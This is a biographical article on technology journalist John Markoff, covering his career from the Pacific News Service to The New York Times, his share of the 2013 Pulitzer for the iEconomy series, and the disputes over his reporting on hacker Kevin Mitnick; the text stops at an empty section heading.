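# John Markoff: his career as a technology reporter and author

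## How did Markoff become a technology reporter?

John Markoff (born 1949) is an American journalist who began writing about Silicon Valley in 1977. He spent eleven years at a small news syndicate, two computer publications and two Bay Area newspapers before The New York Times hired him. He covered technology for the Times from 1988 to 2016 and shared a Pulitzer Prize with colleagues there in 2013. He has also written or co-written six books, most of them about computing and the people who shaped it.

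| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1977–81 | Pacific News Service, San Francisco: freelance reporter |
| 1981–83 | InfoWorld: reporter |
| 1983–85 | San Jose Mercury: columnist on personal computers |
| 1984–85 | Byte: West Coast editor |
| 1985–88 | San Francisco Examiner: reporter |
| 1988–2016 | The New York Times: technology and science reporter |
| 2017 | Computer History Museum, Mountain View: joined as staff historian |
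| 2017–18 | Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Stanford: Berggruen Fellow |
| From 2018 | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: fellow |

Most of the story of Markoff's early years comes from Markoff himself. The fullest version is Riptide's *John Markoff*, a fall 2014 interview with John Geddes, a former managing editor of the Times, for an oral history of journalism and digital technology. Markoff was looking back almost forty years, and some of his recollections need checking against older documents.

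### Activism and the Pacific News Service

Markoff grew up in Palo Alto. As a boy he delivered the Palo Alto Times, and one of the houses on his route later became Steve Jobs's, according to Van Dusen's March 2014 interview, *John Markoff*. He edited his junior high school newspaper, then lost interest in journalism for some years but kept reading it. His model was I. F. Stone, the left-wing Washington reporter. In college he found another in Lincoln Steffens, who had exposed corruption in American cities in the early 1900s.

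Markoff attended Whitman College in Walla Walla, Washington, where he edited the student newspaper and graduated in 1971. He was active in the movement against the Vietnam War, for which he did what activists called power structure research, finding out who held power in companies, the military and government. The researchers took their method from C. Wright Mills and G. William Domhoff, two sociologists who studied the American elite, and worked in small groups around the country. Markoff belonged to one in the Bay Area, the Pacific Study Center. He described the work to Riptide as investigative journalism "without a commercial connection."

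He then took a fellowship to study sociology at the University of Oregon. He decided on his first day that he had made a mistake, but it took him four years to leave, with a master's degree, in 1976. While there, he joined another research group and spent about six months on a 70-page report about corporate farming in the mid-Columbia Basin. He showed the report to the Associated Press bureau chief in Portland when he applied for a job. The bureau chief admired it and asked whether he could do one every day, but didn't hire him.

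Markoff went to the Pacific News Service, a non-profit syndicate in San Francisco, instead of taking the normal route to a big-city newspaper, which was journalism school and then some years at a paper like the Fresno Bee. Sandy Close had founded the service with the scholar Franz Schurmann and ran it. Every week it sent a package of essays and reports, on paper, to about 300 newspapers.

Markoff got into the syndicate partly because he brought his own money. A Quaker family had given him $6,000, he thinks, to investigate the military's presence in Silicon Valley. Close passed the gift through the syndicate, which could handle it because it was a non-profit, kept nothing for overhead, and paid him another $100 a story. He was living on about $3,000 a year, so the gift covered about two years of expenses. During that time he worked from a small office in the city and the Pacific Study Center's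 offices in Mountain View, and took summers off to work at a wilderness camp.

The job was close to what he had been doing as an activist, but his work now appeared in the Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune and the Washington Post. He wrote about surveillance, the military, and increasingly what microprocessors and personal computers would do to society. He told Riptide that around the end of the antiwar movement, he had looked up and found that everyone else had gone home. His view of society had stayed the same, but he had stopped believing that he had the solution. He thinks losing that certainty later suited him to a paper like the Times.

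### Did his headline coin "Star Wars"?

Markoff also told Riptide that the nickname "Star Wars" for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, came from one of his Pacific News Service articles. He said the article's headline writer was the first to use the name, and it stuck after other papers picked up the article.

The dates rule this out. Reagan announced the idea on 23 March 1983, about two years after Markoff had left the syndicate, and the programme got its official name only in the spring of 1984, according to History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars*. By then the nickname was in wide use. *Where do we get 'Star Wars?'* (Lang, 2007), an article from the US Army's missile defence history office, reports that historians at the Missile Defense Agency trace the nickname to the Washington Post of 24 March 1983, which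 quoted Senator Edward Kennedy on Reagan's "reckless Star Wars schemes." An earlier headline would have had to appear within hours of Reagan's speech.

The memory is probably based on a real article, however. On 29 May 1980 the Michigan Daily, the University of Michigan's student newspaper, printed *Arms race becomes real life star wars* (Markoff, 1980), with a credit line describing Markoff as a specialist in military affairs. It opens at a windowless building beside a freeway in Sunnyvale, where the Air Force controlled hundreds of military satellites. Some of the men who worked there called the building the "blue zoo". The article then describes the weapons that each superpower was developing to destroy the other's satellites. The Vought Corporation had a $58 million contract for an American one. An F-15 fighter would carry the device aloft, and it would then home in on a satellite's heat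 and ram it. Testing was to start that year and deployment in 1983.

Markoff quotes an Air Force general telling senators that a fight in space would cross no borders and kill nobody. He contrasts this with arms controllers' fear that a country whose satellites had just been blinded would respond with an all-out nuclear strike. The piece is a good example of the work the Quaker money was meant to support, because it connects a local building, a contractor and a budget to the policy they served.

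A headline on a Markoff article did apply "star wars" to military space projects almost three years before Reagan's speech, though either the syndicate or the student editors could have written it. But the article was about anti-satellite weapons rather than a missile shield, and the phrase was already in use. Fifth Estate's *Star Wars?* (1978), an article on space weapons, had used it in March 1978, the year after the film came out. The Press' *Star Wars coming soon* (1980), a New Zealand newspaper report on airborne lasers, used it a few months after Markoff's article. Lang notes that critics applied the term to various Pentagon space projects before 1983. Markoff seems to have dated his article too late and connected it with Reagan's programme, which made the phrase famous.

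### InfoWorld

By 1981 Markoff was tired of being poor. He looked through the job advertisements in the Palo Alto Times and first called about driving a truck for a new recycling programme, but it had just hired someone. A week later he saw an advertisement for InfoWorld and walked in without an appointment, carrying his clippings. He said the people there thought he knew what he was doing.

InfoWorld began as a much smaller publication, the Intelligent Machines Journal, which Jim Warren founded in 1978 for computer hobbyists. Warren was a former schoolteacher who also created the West Coast Computer Faire. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Intelligent Machines Journal*, he sold it in 1979 to Patrick McGovern's publishing company, the International Data Group, which renamed it in 1980. McGovern began turning it into a weekly newspaper for the personal computer industry. By December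 1980 its subtitle was "The Newspaper for the Microcomputing Community", according to the museum's *InfoWorld*.

Markoff was not literally part of InfoWorld's "original staff", although at least one online biography says he was. The foreword to Michael Swaine and Paul Freiberger's *Fire in the Valley* (2014), a history of the personal computer, is written in the first person, almost certainly by Markoff, who also wrote a foreword to an earlier edition. Its writer recalls reaching InfoWorld in late 1981, at about the same time as Swaine and Freiberger, which was nearly three years after the first issue and well over a year after the change of name. The foreword also wrongly dates the renaming to the summer of 1981, which may be why the newcomers came to look like founders. "Early staff" would be fair, since McGovern's weekly was still taking shape when Markoff arrived.

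Most of the people running InfoWorld were new to the work. Maggie Cannon, the editor-in-chief, had been a secretary, and Markoff's own editor, John Dvorak, had run a small software company. Markoff had only freelanced, but he says in Vice's *How InfoWorld Broke Ground and Pissed Off Steve Jobs in the Process* that he thought he was among the most experienced journalists there. The managing editor, John Barry, recalled that the newspaper had no computers, and that the writers used typewriters and exchanged copy with the typesetters by mail.

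Markoff's first story was about a printer interface, and he included every technical specification he had. The copy editor, Eva Langfeldt, handed it back and explained that he was writing for consumers. A later article brought InfoWorld attention outside its niche. In it, he reported that a portable computer switched on aboard an airliner could interfere with the flight. The Osborne 1, an early machine barely small enough to carry, emitted radio signals across the spectrum, including some frequencies that aircraft used for landing.

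He also saw how the industry's leaders reacted to press coverage. About two weeks after he arrived, he walked into Freiberger's office and found him holding the telephone away from his ear. Steve Jobs was shouting on the other end because he had learned that InfoWorld was about to print the code names of two secret Apple projects, Lisa and Macintosh, but the paper ran the story anyway.

Markoff thinks he differed from his colleagues in having already seen where computers were heading. He had absorbed Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, and had read a British book of the 1970s on how microprocessors would change society. He had also made friends with one of the designers of the Alto, an experimental computer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and had seen one perhaps as early as 1979. Unlike the hobbyists' computers, the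 Altos were linked in a network, and from them Markoff concluded that there would be a computer on every desk and that the computers would be connected. Markoff says Jobs saw the Altos too, but as late as 1984 had not realized that computers would be connected.

Markoff became the reporter who wrote about technology's social effects, first at the syndicate and then at InfoWorld. He wrongly assumed that newspapers would move to an electronic form and stay profitable, perhaps more so than before. He told Riptide that modems were so slow then that it was hard to see what fast connections would do.

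He had doubts about the new work almost at once. In the fall of 1981 Cannon took the staff to Comdex, the big computer trade show, and they rode to the airport in a limousine. Markoff didn't want anyone to see him in it. At an evening party given by an equipment maker, he looked across an enormous bowl of shrimp and saw Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog. In 2014 he said that technology reporters as a group, himself included, had come too close to the people they covered and had not told the hard stories well enough.

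Riptide's *Deborah Branscum*, another interview from the same series, describes Markoff's dramatic exit from InfoWorld. Branscum, a copy editor who had been there for less than a month, recalls a staff meeting around a long conference table, led by the editor, Stewart Alsop. Markoff and Swaine walked in, slid their resignation letters down the table towards Alsop, and announced that they were leaving. Branscum gives neither a reason nor a date, but her own career suggests that this happened around the middle of 1983. She started as a fact checker at the magazine Mother Jones in January 1979, stayed three and a half years and then freelanced for about a year. That fits the year Markoff's biographies give for his departure.

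### Byte, the Mercury and the Examiner

Markoff was looking for work at a good time. *Tech Beat* (Geddes, 2015) describes computer magazines as among the great successes of American publishing in those years. The first issue of PC World, in 1983, had more pages than any previous magazine's first issue, and by one count McGovern's company had launched 170 publications by 1989. Outside the trade, however, computer journalism still had little prestige. Denise Caruso, who covered the subject in San Francisco in the 1980s, told Geddes that mentioning her work at a party would clear the room.

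Between 1983 and 1985 the San Jose Mercury ran Markoff's column about personal computers. In 1984 he became West Coast editor of Byte, one of the oldest computer magazines, launched in 1975. World Economic Forum's *John Markoff* gives the title as West Coast technical editor. He had never meant to be an engineer, but he had learned some programming in graduate school because he needed it for statistics. He had also often gone to the early computer fairs, though he says he was always on the edge of the hobbyists' world.

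Harper & Row published Markoff's first book, *The High Cost of High Tech: The Dark Side of the Chip*, in 1985, while he was moving from Byte to his first newspaper staff job. He wrote it with Lenny Siegel. After four years in the computer press, Markoff was still interested in the industry's harms as well as its products.

Markoff covered Silicon Valley for the San Francisco Examiner from 1985 to 1988. Geddes describes a pecking order, encouraged by the technology companies, in which national newspapers came first, then strong regional ones, and then the trade press and consumer magazines. Markoff had spent four years mostly at the bottom of that order, so the move was a step up. In 1987 the Examiner nominated him for a Pulitzer Prize. Newspapers enter their own reporters' work, so the nomination reflects his editors' opinion of him, not the judges'. In 1988 he received the Software Publishers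 Award for best news reporting, according to the reference entry *Markoff, John 1949–*. The New York Times hired him in March of that year.

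## What did he report for The New York Times, and what was his share of the Pulitzer Prize?

Markoff succeeded David Sanger as the technology writer at the Times in New York in 1988, when Sanger left for Japan. The job was about four years old, and Sanger had shaped it as the paper's one technology writer. Andrew Pollack also covered Silicon Valley from San Francisco, but had to cover banking as well. In 1992 Markoff succeeded Pollack and moved back to the Bay Area. By then the Times covered banking from New York, so he could spend all his time on chips, networks and computers. His only help was a freelancer, Larry Fisher.

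Markoff told Riptide that the paper's idea of technology narrowed while he was there. When he arrived, the technology reporters who met every week included one who covered the chemical industry and another who covered energy. At one point during the internet boom, which he dates from 1996, the Times had Markoff and Matt Richtel on the story, while The Wall Street Journal had, by his estimate, 13 reporters. By 2014 the Times had seven technology reporters in San Francisco, and he was no longer one of them.

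Markoff became well known, which he didn't enjoy. At a conference in the early 1990s, someone suggested he was a brand name, and he was aghast because he wanted to stay out of his own stories. In 1997 or 1998, he and other prominent technology reporters, including Walt Mossberg, Kara Swisher and Steven Levy, discussed starting a news site. As he heard it, a venture capitalist wrote a $10 million offer on a napkin that night. Nobody would commit, and the plan collapsed. Markoff said he already had all the platform he would ever need.

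He wrote for the science section from 2010 through 2015, then returned to the business section in 2016 to cover Silicon Valley again. Some accounts say he left the paper on 1 December 2016, but Markoff has given the year as 2017. The 2016 date is probably right for the end of his staff job. His next posts began in 2017, and he still contributed to the Times that year, including an April obituary of Robert Taylor, who had managed the PARC laboratory where engineers built the Alto.

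### From the internet worm to Google's car

Markoff told Riptide that everything he was proud of had come from "turning over a rock and finding something." He hated the race for scoops about Silicon Valley companies, though it was a big part of his job. His best-known stories include both discoveries of his own and company scoops, and several were less exclusive than they now seem.

On 2 November 1988, eight months after Markoff joined the Times, a program that copied itself from machine to machine spread across the internet and slowed or stopped several thousand computers. A friend of the program's author telephoned the Times anonymously to explain that it was an experiment gone wrong, and accidentally referred to the author by the initials RTM. Markoff matched them to Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, using a standard network command that displayed the name behind a user's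 login. The Times named Morris on 5 November and reported that his father was a computer security expert at the National Security Agency. In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Markoff and Katie Hafner retold the case in their 1991 book *Cyberpunk*, which also covers Kevin Mitnick.

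Markoff had covered surveillance at the Pacific News Service, and he returned to the subject in 1993 when he reported on the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration wanted manufacturers to put this chip into telephones to scramble calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Markoff's front-page report appeared on 16 April, at most hours before the White House announced the plan that day.

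His front-page follow-up on 2 June 1994 did more damage to the Clipper plan. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had found a way round the wiretap. Each call carried a block of data that investigators could use to find the right key, but the receiving device checked that block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A modified device could try false blocks until one passed, and its owner could then hold a scrambled conversation that the government couldn't decode. The government later gave up on Clipper.

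On 8 December 1993, Markoff published one of the first articles about the World Wide Web in a major newspaper. Some people credit it as the first in any newspaper, but that is uncertain because the Web had been public for more than two years. The article was mainly about Mosaic, a free program from the University of Illinois that let people move around the internet by clicking on words and pictures. Its opening image, a map to buried treasure, describes Mosaic, though it is often quoted as a description of the Web. Markoff was early in telling business readers why the program mattered. Four months later one of Mosaic's developers, Marc Andreessen, co-founded the company that became Netscape.

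On 9 November 2002, Markoff reported that the Pentagon was developing a system, Total Information Awareness, to search Americans' e-mail, calling records, bank and credit card transactions and travel documents for signs of terrorism. John Poindexter, President Reagan's former national security adviser, ran the project. It wasn't secret, but few people outside the field had noticed it. Markoff drew on Pentagon documents and Poindexter's speeches, and he had reported Poindexter's appointment that February. Five days after the November article, the Times columnist William Safire attacked the system, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding.

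Markoff's story on Google's self-driving cars, published on 9 October 2010, depended on the company's cooperation. He rode in one, a Toyota Prius, with an engineer behind the wheel. He reported that seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with only occasional help. In the only accident, another driver had hit a Google car from behind at a traffic light. Google published its own announcement the same day.

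In June 2012 Markoff wrote about a Google neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells. It ran on 16,000 processors and learned to detect cats from 10 million images taken from YouTube videos, without being told what a cat was. The researchers had publicly posted their paper the previous December. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled the best earlier accuracy at recognizing objects from a list of 20,000 categories. The paper reported a smaller improvement of 70 percent, to 15.8 percent accuracy. The article still introduced many readers to a method that came to dominate AI.

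### The iEconomy series

The Times had nominated Markoff for a Pulitzer in 1995, 1998 and 2000, without success. When he did share one, it was for a series that other reporters led. The Pulitzer Prizes (2013) list nine articles as the winning work:

| Part | Date in 2012 | Reporters | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 January | Charles Duhigg, Keith Bradsher | Why Apple makes iPhones in China |
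| 2 | 25 January | Duhigg, David Barboza | Working conditions in Chinese factories |
| 3 | 29 April | Duhigg, David Kocieniewski | How Apple reduces its taxes |
| 4 | 24 June | David Segal | Pay in Apple's shops |
| 5 | 4 August | Bill Vlasic, Hiroko Tabuchi, Duhigg | How Nissan came to Tennessee |
| 6 | 19 August | John Markoff | Robots in factories and warehouses |
| 7 | 7 October | Duhigg, Steve Lohr | Software patents |
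| 8 | 17 November | David Streitfeld | Making a living from apps |
| 9 | 27 December | Bradsher, Duhigg | Changes in Chinese factories |

Accounts differ on the length of the series. The Times published nine parts under the series name. Longform's *The iEconomy (Pt. 1-7)* has seven because it dates from before the series ended. Some biographies of Duhigg count ten articles, probably including a companion piece without a part number. Markoff's article has also caused some confusion because it appeared online on 18 August as "Skilled Work, Without the Worker", while the Pulitzer site has the same text under a different headline and the next day's date.

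In Part 1, Duhigg and Bradsher explained why Apple thought it couldn't make iPhones in the United States. Executives told them that speed and scale mattered more than wages. One described a foreman in China waking 8,000 workers in their dormitories around midnight to fit a redesigned screen, though Foxconn, the manufacturer, said its rules made such a shift impossible. Markoff reported on factories that didn't need so many workers.

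*Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012) begins with two Philips plants that make electric shavers. In Zhuhai, on the Chinese coast, hundreds of people assembled them by hand. In Drachten, in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms did the same work, guided by video cameras. One arm made three bends in each pair of connector wires and slid the wires into holes almost too small to see. The arms moved so fast that Philips kept them in glass cages to protect the staff. Drachten had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as Zhuhai.

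He found a similar contrast within one warehouse in Newburgh, New York, where the grocery wholesaler C & S supplied a supermarket chain. The older part covered almost half a million square feet, and hundreds of people worked there with forklifts and pallet jacks. At the far end, a system from the start-up Symbotic took up 30,000 square feet and needed a handful of technicians. Its 168 robots, each the size of a go-cart, travelled the aisles at up to 25 miles an hour to fetch cases of food. A large robot arm stacked the cases in the order supermarket staff would unpack them. Markoff doesn't say how many shavers each Philips plant made or how much food each part of the warehouse handled, so the comparisons show that a few people could run such places, but not how much more each worker produced.

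His figures on cost came from Ron Potter, who worked for an automation consulting firm and had offered a spreadsheet to visitors at a trade show. In Potter's example, a company paid $250,000 for a robotic system that replaced two machine operators, each earning $50,000 a year. Over 15 years the system saved $3.5 million in labour and productivity. The two salaries account for $1.5 million of that. The other $2 million must have come from higher output or other savings, which the article doesn't break down. The savings on salaries alone would have covered the price of the system in two and a half years.

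The best evidence of job losses came from a Kroger supermarket warehouse in Tolleson, Arizona. A German system for storing and retrieving cases had eliminated 106 jobs there, about a fifth of the workforce. Robotics executives told Markoff that automation would create skilled jobs in running and servicing the machines. In Tolleson, senior union members got the maintenance work at first, but it later went to the German company, which hired non-union workers. Josh Graves, a 29-year-old who had worked there since leaving high school, now drove a small machine while a computerized voice told him where to go. The work had become easier on the body, but the computer set the pace, and managers could track his work to the minute.

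Markoff also included the views of doubters. Bran Ferren, a veteran robot designer, said he had once been naive about robots that could do anything. People were still better at fiddly jobs such as wiggling a car radiator into place or slipping on a hose. Markoff listed other work that machines couldn't yet do, including construction on unpredictable sites and small-batch assembly, but added that the list was getting shorter. Near the top of the article, he wrote, "This is the future." He later became less sure that robots would cause mass unemployment.

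The article complicated the series' argument. If robots did the assembly, a company would have less reason to make its products in China, and factories might return to the United States or Europe with few of the old jobs. In Milpitas, California, Markoff visited a solar-panel plant where a banner celebrated bringing jobs back to the state, but robots did almost all the precise work. Frans van Houten, the chief executive of Philips, thought even this chance to bring factories back might not last, because Chinese manufacturers were going to use robots too.

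### Whose prize was it?

The Pulitzer board gave the prize to the staff of the Times for a "penetrating look into business practices by Apple and other technology companies." Duhigg, Bradsher and Barboza collected it. Markoff was the sole author of one of the nine articles, while Duhigg wrote or co-wrote six.

In the biography he supplied to Riptide, Markoff says he won as part of a Times project on "labor and automation." "Labor" is reasonable, since most of the series dealt with the people who made, sold or wrote software for Apple's products. Automation was the main subject of only his own part. The paper's nomination letter lists six things the series revealed, and robots aren't among them. They appear further down, as a "disturbing glimpse of the future." Markoff was entitled to say that he shared the prize, but his description would give a reader the wrong idea of what it was for.

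The emphasis on Apple annoyed some people who followed the company. In a February 2013 article for Fortune, *The NY Times wins a prize, but not for its Apple reporting*, Elmer-DeWitt (2013) pointed out that seven of the nine parts were about Apple and called the articles on cars and robots "detours". He argued that Apple's competitors also sent work abroad, avoided taxes, used patents as weapons and paid even less attention to labour abuses, but that Apple attracted readers and was an easy target. After the Pulitzer announcement that April, he repeated the criticism in *‘The New York Times’ Gets Its Pulitzer for Picking on Apple* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) and noted that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had rejected any suggestion that the company didn't care about its suppliers' workers.

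The complaint about the balance of the series is fair, but the reporters didn't hide problems elsewhere in the industry. Part 2 says that investigators had documented bleak conditions at factories supplying Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and others. It also gives a reason for treating Apple differently: executives at several suppliers said that Hewlett-Packard and some other customers allowed them slightly more profit if they spent it on better conditions. Elmer-DeWitt's objection hardly applies to Markoff's article, which uses Apple mainly as a point of comparison.

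FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, made the opposite criticism, that the Times had paid too little attention to labor conditions at Apple. FAIR's *Letting Apple Off the Hook for Labor Abuses* counted 385 Times articles about Apple in the year before the series began. The word "genius" appeared in them 19 times and "labor" 12 times. Apple calls its shop technicians geniuses, which may have inflated the first number, but the second is low for a company with hundreds of thousands of people assembling its products. FAIR argued that Times reporters could hardly blame customers for accepting conditions the paper had seldom told them about.

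In its nomination letter, the Times said the series had led to raises of 25 percent for more than a million workers in the Chinese factories and up to 20 percent for some 30,000 employees in Apple's shops. It said the series had also led Apple to triple its social responsibility staff and promise to spend $100 million on making some computers in the United States, and Congress to open an investigation into technology companies' taxes. Goldsmith Awards' *The iEconomy* (2013), which lists the series as a finalist for an investigative reporting prize, credits it with much the same changes.

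These changes happened after the Times began asking questions, but the paper called them a direct result in a letter arguing for a prize. Apple confirmed the raises in its shops but wouldn't say what had prompted them. In China, the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group that Apple had joined in January 2012, inspected Foxconn's plants and confronted its chairman with the violations it found. Advocacy groups had also been pressing Apple for years. The articles probably made all this pressure harder to ignore. Part 9 also reports that many workers were still doing illegal overtime, and that some wanted more of it because they needed the money. None of the changes in the letter involved robots, so little of the credit for them belongs to Markoff's part of the series.

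### Too close to the industry

Markoff gave the Riptide interview about a year and a half after the prize, when he was writing for the science section and had moved away from reporting scoops.

He linked technology reporters' closeness to the industry, including his own, to the amount of money in it, which he thought was dangerous for journalism. When Geddes asked whether the press paid too much attention to Apple, he replied, "Clearly, we do." He thought the paper's technology coverage had shrunk to four companies, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple, which he found "bizarre and frustrating." He thought there was, if anything, too much discussion of technology's social effects, and that much of it followed a formula. He was more worried that computing had crowded out every other kind of technology.

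Apple refused the iEconomy reporters interviews, so they built a database of hundreds of its current and former executives and contacted each one. Many hung up, but more than six dozen insiders talked. Markoff's part of the series relied more on access granted by companies. Philips and the companies that built or sold robots supplied much of his evidence. One of them, Adept Technology, had made both the arms in Drachten and the lettuce-packing robots, and its chief executive described to him the labour that the packing robots saved. Graves and a Teamsters official gave him the workers' side.

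Markoff also expected automation to reach journalism. About ten years earlier, he had watched a system at Intel's laboratories pick out the highlights of a basketball game from cues such as crowd noise, and he had thought it could cover a city council meeting just as well. He told Geddes that software would take over routine reports and that human reporters, possibly fewer of them, would have to spend their time finding out what people needed to know but weren't being told.

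## Was his coverage of Kevin Mitnick fair?

Kevin Mitnick (1963–2023) was a hacker from Los Angeles whom Markoff began writing about in 1981. By the mid-1990s Mitnick was the best-known hacker in America. Mitnick's supporters and several journalists blamed Markoff for making him look far more dangerous than he was, and objected to how Markoff got the story of his capture.

The dispute is partly factual, about what Mitnick did and what Markoff did while the FBI was looking for Mitnick. It is also about a reporter's duties, such as whether he should follow a friend on a hunt for someone he writes about, and then write a book with that friend. Markoff was mostly right about Mitnick's crimes, with one bad exception, but his own conduct is harder to defend.

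### From *Cyberpunk* to *Takedown*

Mitnick is one of three hackers profiled in *Cyberpunk*, Markoff's 1991 book with Katie Hafner. He wanted payment for interviews, but Markoff and Hafner refused and relied on other people, including two of his former accomplices. In *Kevin Mitnick Answers*, a 2003 interview with readers of the website Slashdot, Mitnick said he believed they had portrayed him badly out of malice because he wouldn't cooperate. Markoff said that Mitnick used to drive around Las Vegas with copies of the book in the trunk of his car to give to admirers.

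Mitnick disappeared in 1992 while under court supervision after a conviction for computer fraud. On 4 July 1994 the Times ran Markoff's article about the search for him on its front page, under the headline "Cyberspace's Most Wanted: Hacker Eludes F.B.I. Pursuit."

On Christmas Day that year, someone broke into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Markoff reported the break-in on the front page on 23 January 1995. He and Shimomura at first suspected a group of hackers in Philadelphia. Shimomura's stolen files then turned up at The Well, a Bay Area online service, which asked him for help. He traced the intruder to Raleigh, North Carolina. FBI agents and a local task force arrested Mitnick there at 1:30 a.m. on 15 February, according to the Department of Justice's *Fugitive Computer Hacker Arrested in North Carolina* (1995). Markoff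 was in Raleigh too, and the Times published his story the next day.

*Takedown*, the book about the chase, came out in January 1996. Shimomura is the narrator, but Markoff did the writing.

### Did he exaggerate?

Charles Platt, a novelist who also wrote about computers, reviewed *Takedown* in December 1995 for the online newsletter Computer Underground Digest. Markoff answered him almost line by line on The Well. McCullagh forwarded the review and Markoff's first reply to a mailing list in *Mitnick* (1996), and the argument continues in *Mitnick #2*, *Mitnick #3* and *Mitnick #4* (all 1996).

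Platt mainly complained that Markoff had turned a fairly obscure hacker into a public figure. He thought the 1994 article contained no news, because Mitnick had vanished long before and nobody had seen him since. He also thought the police had largely lost interest until the article embarrassed them.

Markoff replied that Mitnick had already received national attention for cases in 1981 and 1987, and that the Los Angeles Times had called him a "darkside hacker" before *Cyberpunk* did. The news in 1994 was the size of the search, which Markoff said involved three FBI agents working full time, along with US marshals, telephone companies and an investigator from California's motor vehicle department. The FBI had also told cellular telephone companies that it believed Mitnick had stolen software from at least six manufacturers.

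Markoff had the stronger case on this point. Mitnick later blamed both Markoff and John Johnson, a Los Angeles Times reporter, for sensationalizing his case, which supports the claim that the publicity didn't begin with Markoff. Platt had also written that Mitnick had never been accused of deliberate damage. Markoff replied that a group including Mitnick had done more than $100,000 of damage at US Leasing, a San Francisco company, in 1980. Platt called this a smear unless Markoff could show that Mitnick took part. Markoff answered that a court had convicted Mitnick in that case in 1982 and that he had spent 90 days in juvenile detention.

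Platt was right about the label, however. The 1994 article called Mitnick "one of the nation's most wanted computer criminals", and Platt could find no sign that the FBI had ranked him that way. In Salon's *A conversation with John Markoff* (1995), Markoff said, "I made that call," and explained that he based it on the number of agencies looking for Mitnick and unable to find him. That is a reasonable basis for saying that many people wanted to catch him, but readers would probably have taken "most wanted" for an official description.

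Platt also objected to the word "vandalize" in Markoff's report of the arrest, saying Mitnick hadn't intentionally damaged anything. Markoff answered that Mitnick was secretly sharing security flaws with other intruders, which he called about the most damaging thing anyone could do to the internet community. Sharing the flaws may have been a serious harm, but it isn't vandalism in the ordinary sense.

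The worst charge concerns NORAD, the command that watches North American airspace for attack. Mitnick said in 2003 that *Cyberpunk* repeated a false story that he had broken into NORAD's computers, and that the 1994 article stated it as fact and claimed he had foreshadowed the film *WarGames*. The strongest testimony against the story comes from Markoff's co-author, Hafner. She told the Los Angeles Times in January 1996 that in all her research she had found no evidence that it was more than a myth, and that people often blamed Mitnick for things he hadn't done (*Criminal Exploits of Super Hacker Described as More Myth Than Fact*). The story didn't come up in Markoff's exchange with Platt. It matters more than the quarrel over adjectives because a teenager who can break into the country's air defences is a different sort of threat from one who steals software.

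Markoff's opinion of Mitnick was milder than Mitnick's reputation. He told Salon that Mitnick was a hardened criminal who had been given many chances, though "no way" a national menace and not a terrorist. But his publisher, Hyperion, advertised *Takedown* with Mitnick's police photograph and the line "He could have crippled the world."

Platt accepted some corrections of detail and concluded that Markoff's overall view was sincere, though he still disagreed with it. Other critics stayed angry. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Times Web Page Target of Hackers* reported that in September 1998 a group calling itself Hacking for Girlies broke into the New York Times's website in support of Mitnick, who was still in jail, and singled out Markoff for ridicule.

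### Did he take part in the hunt?

Markoff and Shimomura were friends who skied together. Garfinkel wrote in *Flame War Over Hacker's Story*, a January 1996 article for the San Jose Mercury News, that Shimomura kept Markoff informed throughout the chase and invited him to Raleigh. Markoff sat in a van there with Shimomura and a Sprint Cellular engineer while they searched for the signal from Mitnick's phone.

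Markoff told Garfinkel that he was in the van as a Times reporter and had identified himself as one. But Sal Cinquegrani, a Sprint spokesman who had spoken to one of the technicians and a supervisor, said the staff had assumed that Markoff worked with Shimomura and had learned that he was a reporter only when the FBI agents did. The agents then asked Markoff to leave, and he did.

Jonathan Littman, a journalist who had talked to Mitnick by telephone for much of his time on the run, interviewed the engineers for *The Fugitive Game*, a rival book published in the same month as *Takedown*. *Re: New Mitnick Book*, a post by Young (1996), quotes the passage in which a Sprint engineer named Murphy recalls a colleague telling two of the agents that Markoff had written a book about Mitnick. "They freaked," Murphy said, because they thought Markoff would warn Mitnick so that he could write another.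 Murphy added that the engineers hadn't been trying either to hide this from the agents or to tell them. The engineers seem to have known who Markoff was before the agents did, which gives Markoff's version some support over the Sprint spokesman's.

The passage is worse for Markoff on whether he helped the investigation. *New Mitnick Book* (Young, 1996) reproduced a letter that he and Shimomura wrote to Littman in October 1995. They said that Markoff had discussed the story with his editors, flown to Raleigh six hours after Shimomura and been there "only as an observer," and they denied that he had assisted the investigation in any way. But Murphy remembered a dinner two nights before the arrest where Markoff told the engineers and FBI agents about Mitnick's habits, the people Mitnick had quarrelled with and some of his aliases. Murphy recognized one alias and later found a company memo about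 someone who had recently used it to try to deceive Sprint's staff. If Murphy's memory is right, Markoff did help, perhaps without meaning to.

John Kent Walker Jr., a former federal prosecutor who had worked on the case, told Garfinkel that Markoff had done nothing illegal as far as he knew, and described him as "a source of information about Kevin Mitnick." Walker was defending Markoff, but being a source for investigators is not quite the same as observing them. Markoff said that when Walker asked him whether Mitnick was dangerous, he only repeated what he had already published, including that Mitnick had ended one arrest in tears, handcuffed over the hood of a detective's car.

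Markoff also had a personal stake in the story, because the intruder had been reading his e-mail at The Well. He left this out of his first report of the arrest, although his editors wanted to include it. He told Salon that the intruder could read almost anyone's mail there, including that of dozens of other reporters, so he hadn't thought he needed to single himself out. "It was a wrong call," he said. No correction by the Times has come to light, and this admission is the closest thing to one. Mitnick said that The Well had demanded a retraction of Markoff's figure for the damage it suffered, but he is the only source for this.

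### The book deal and the film

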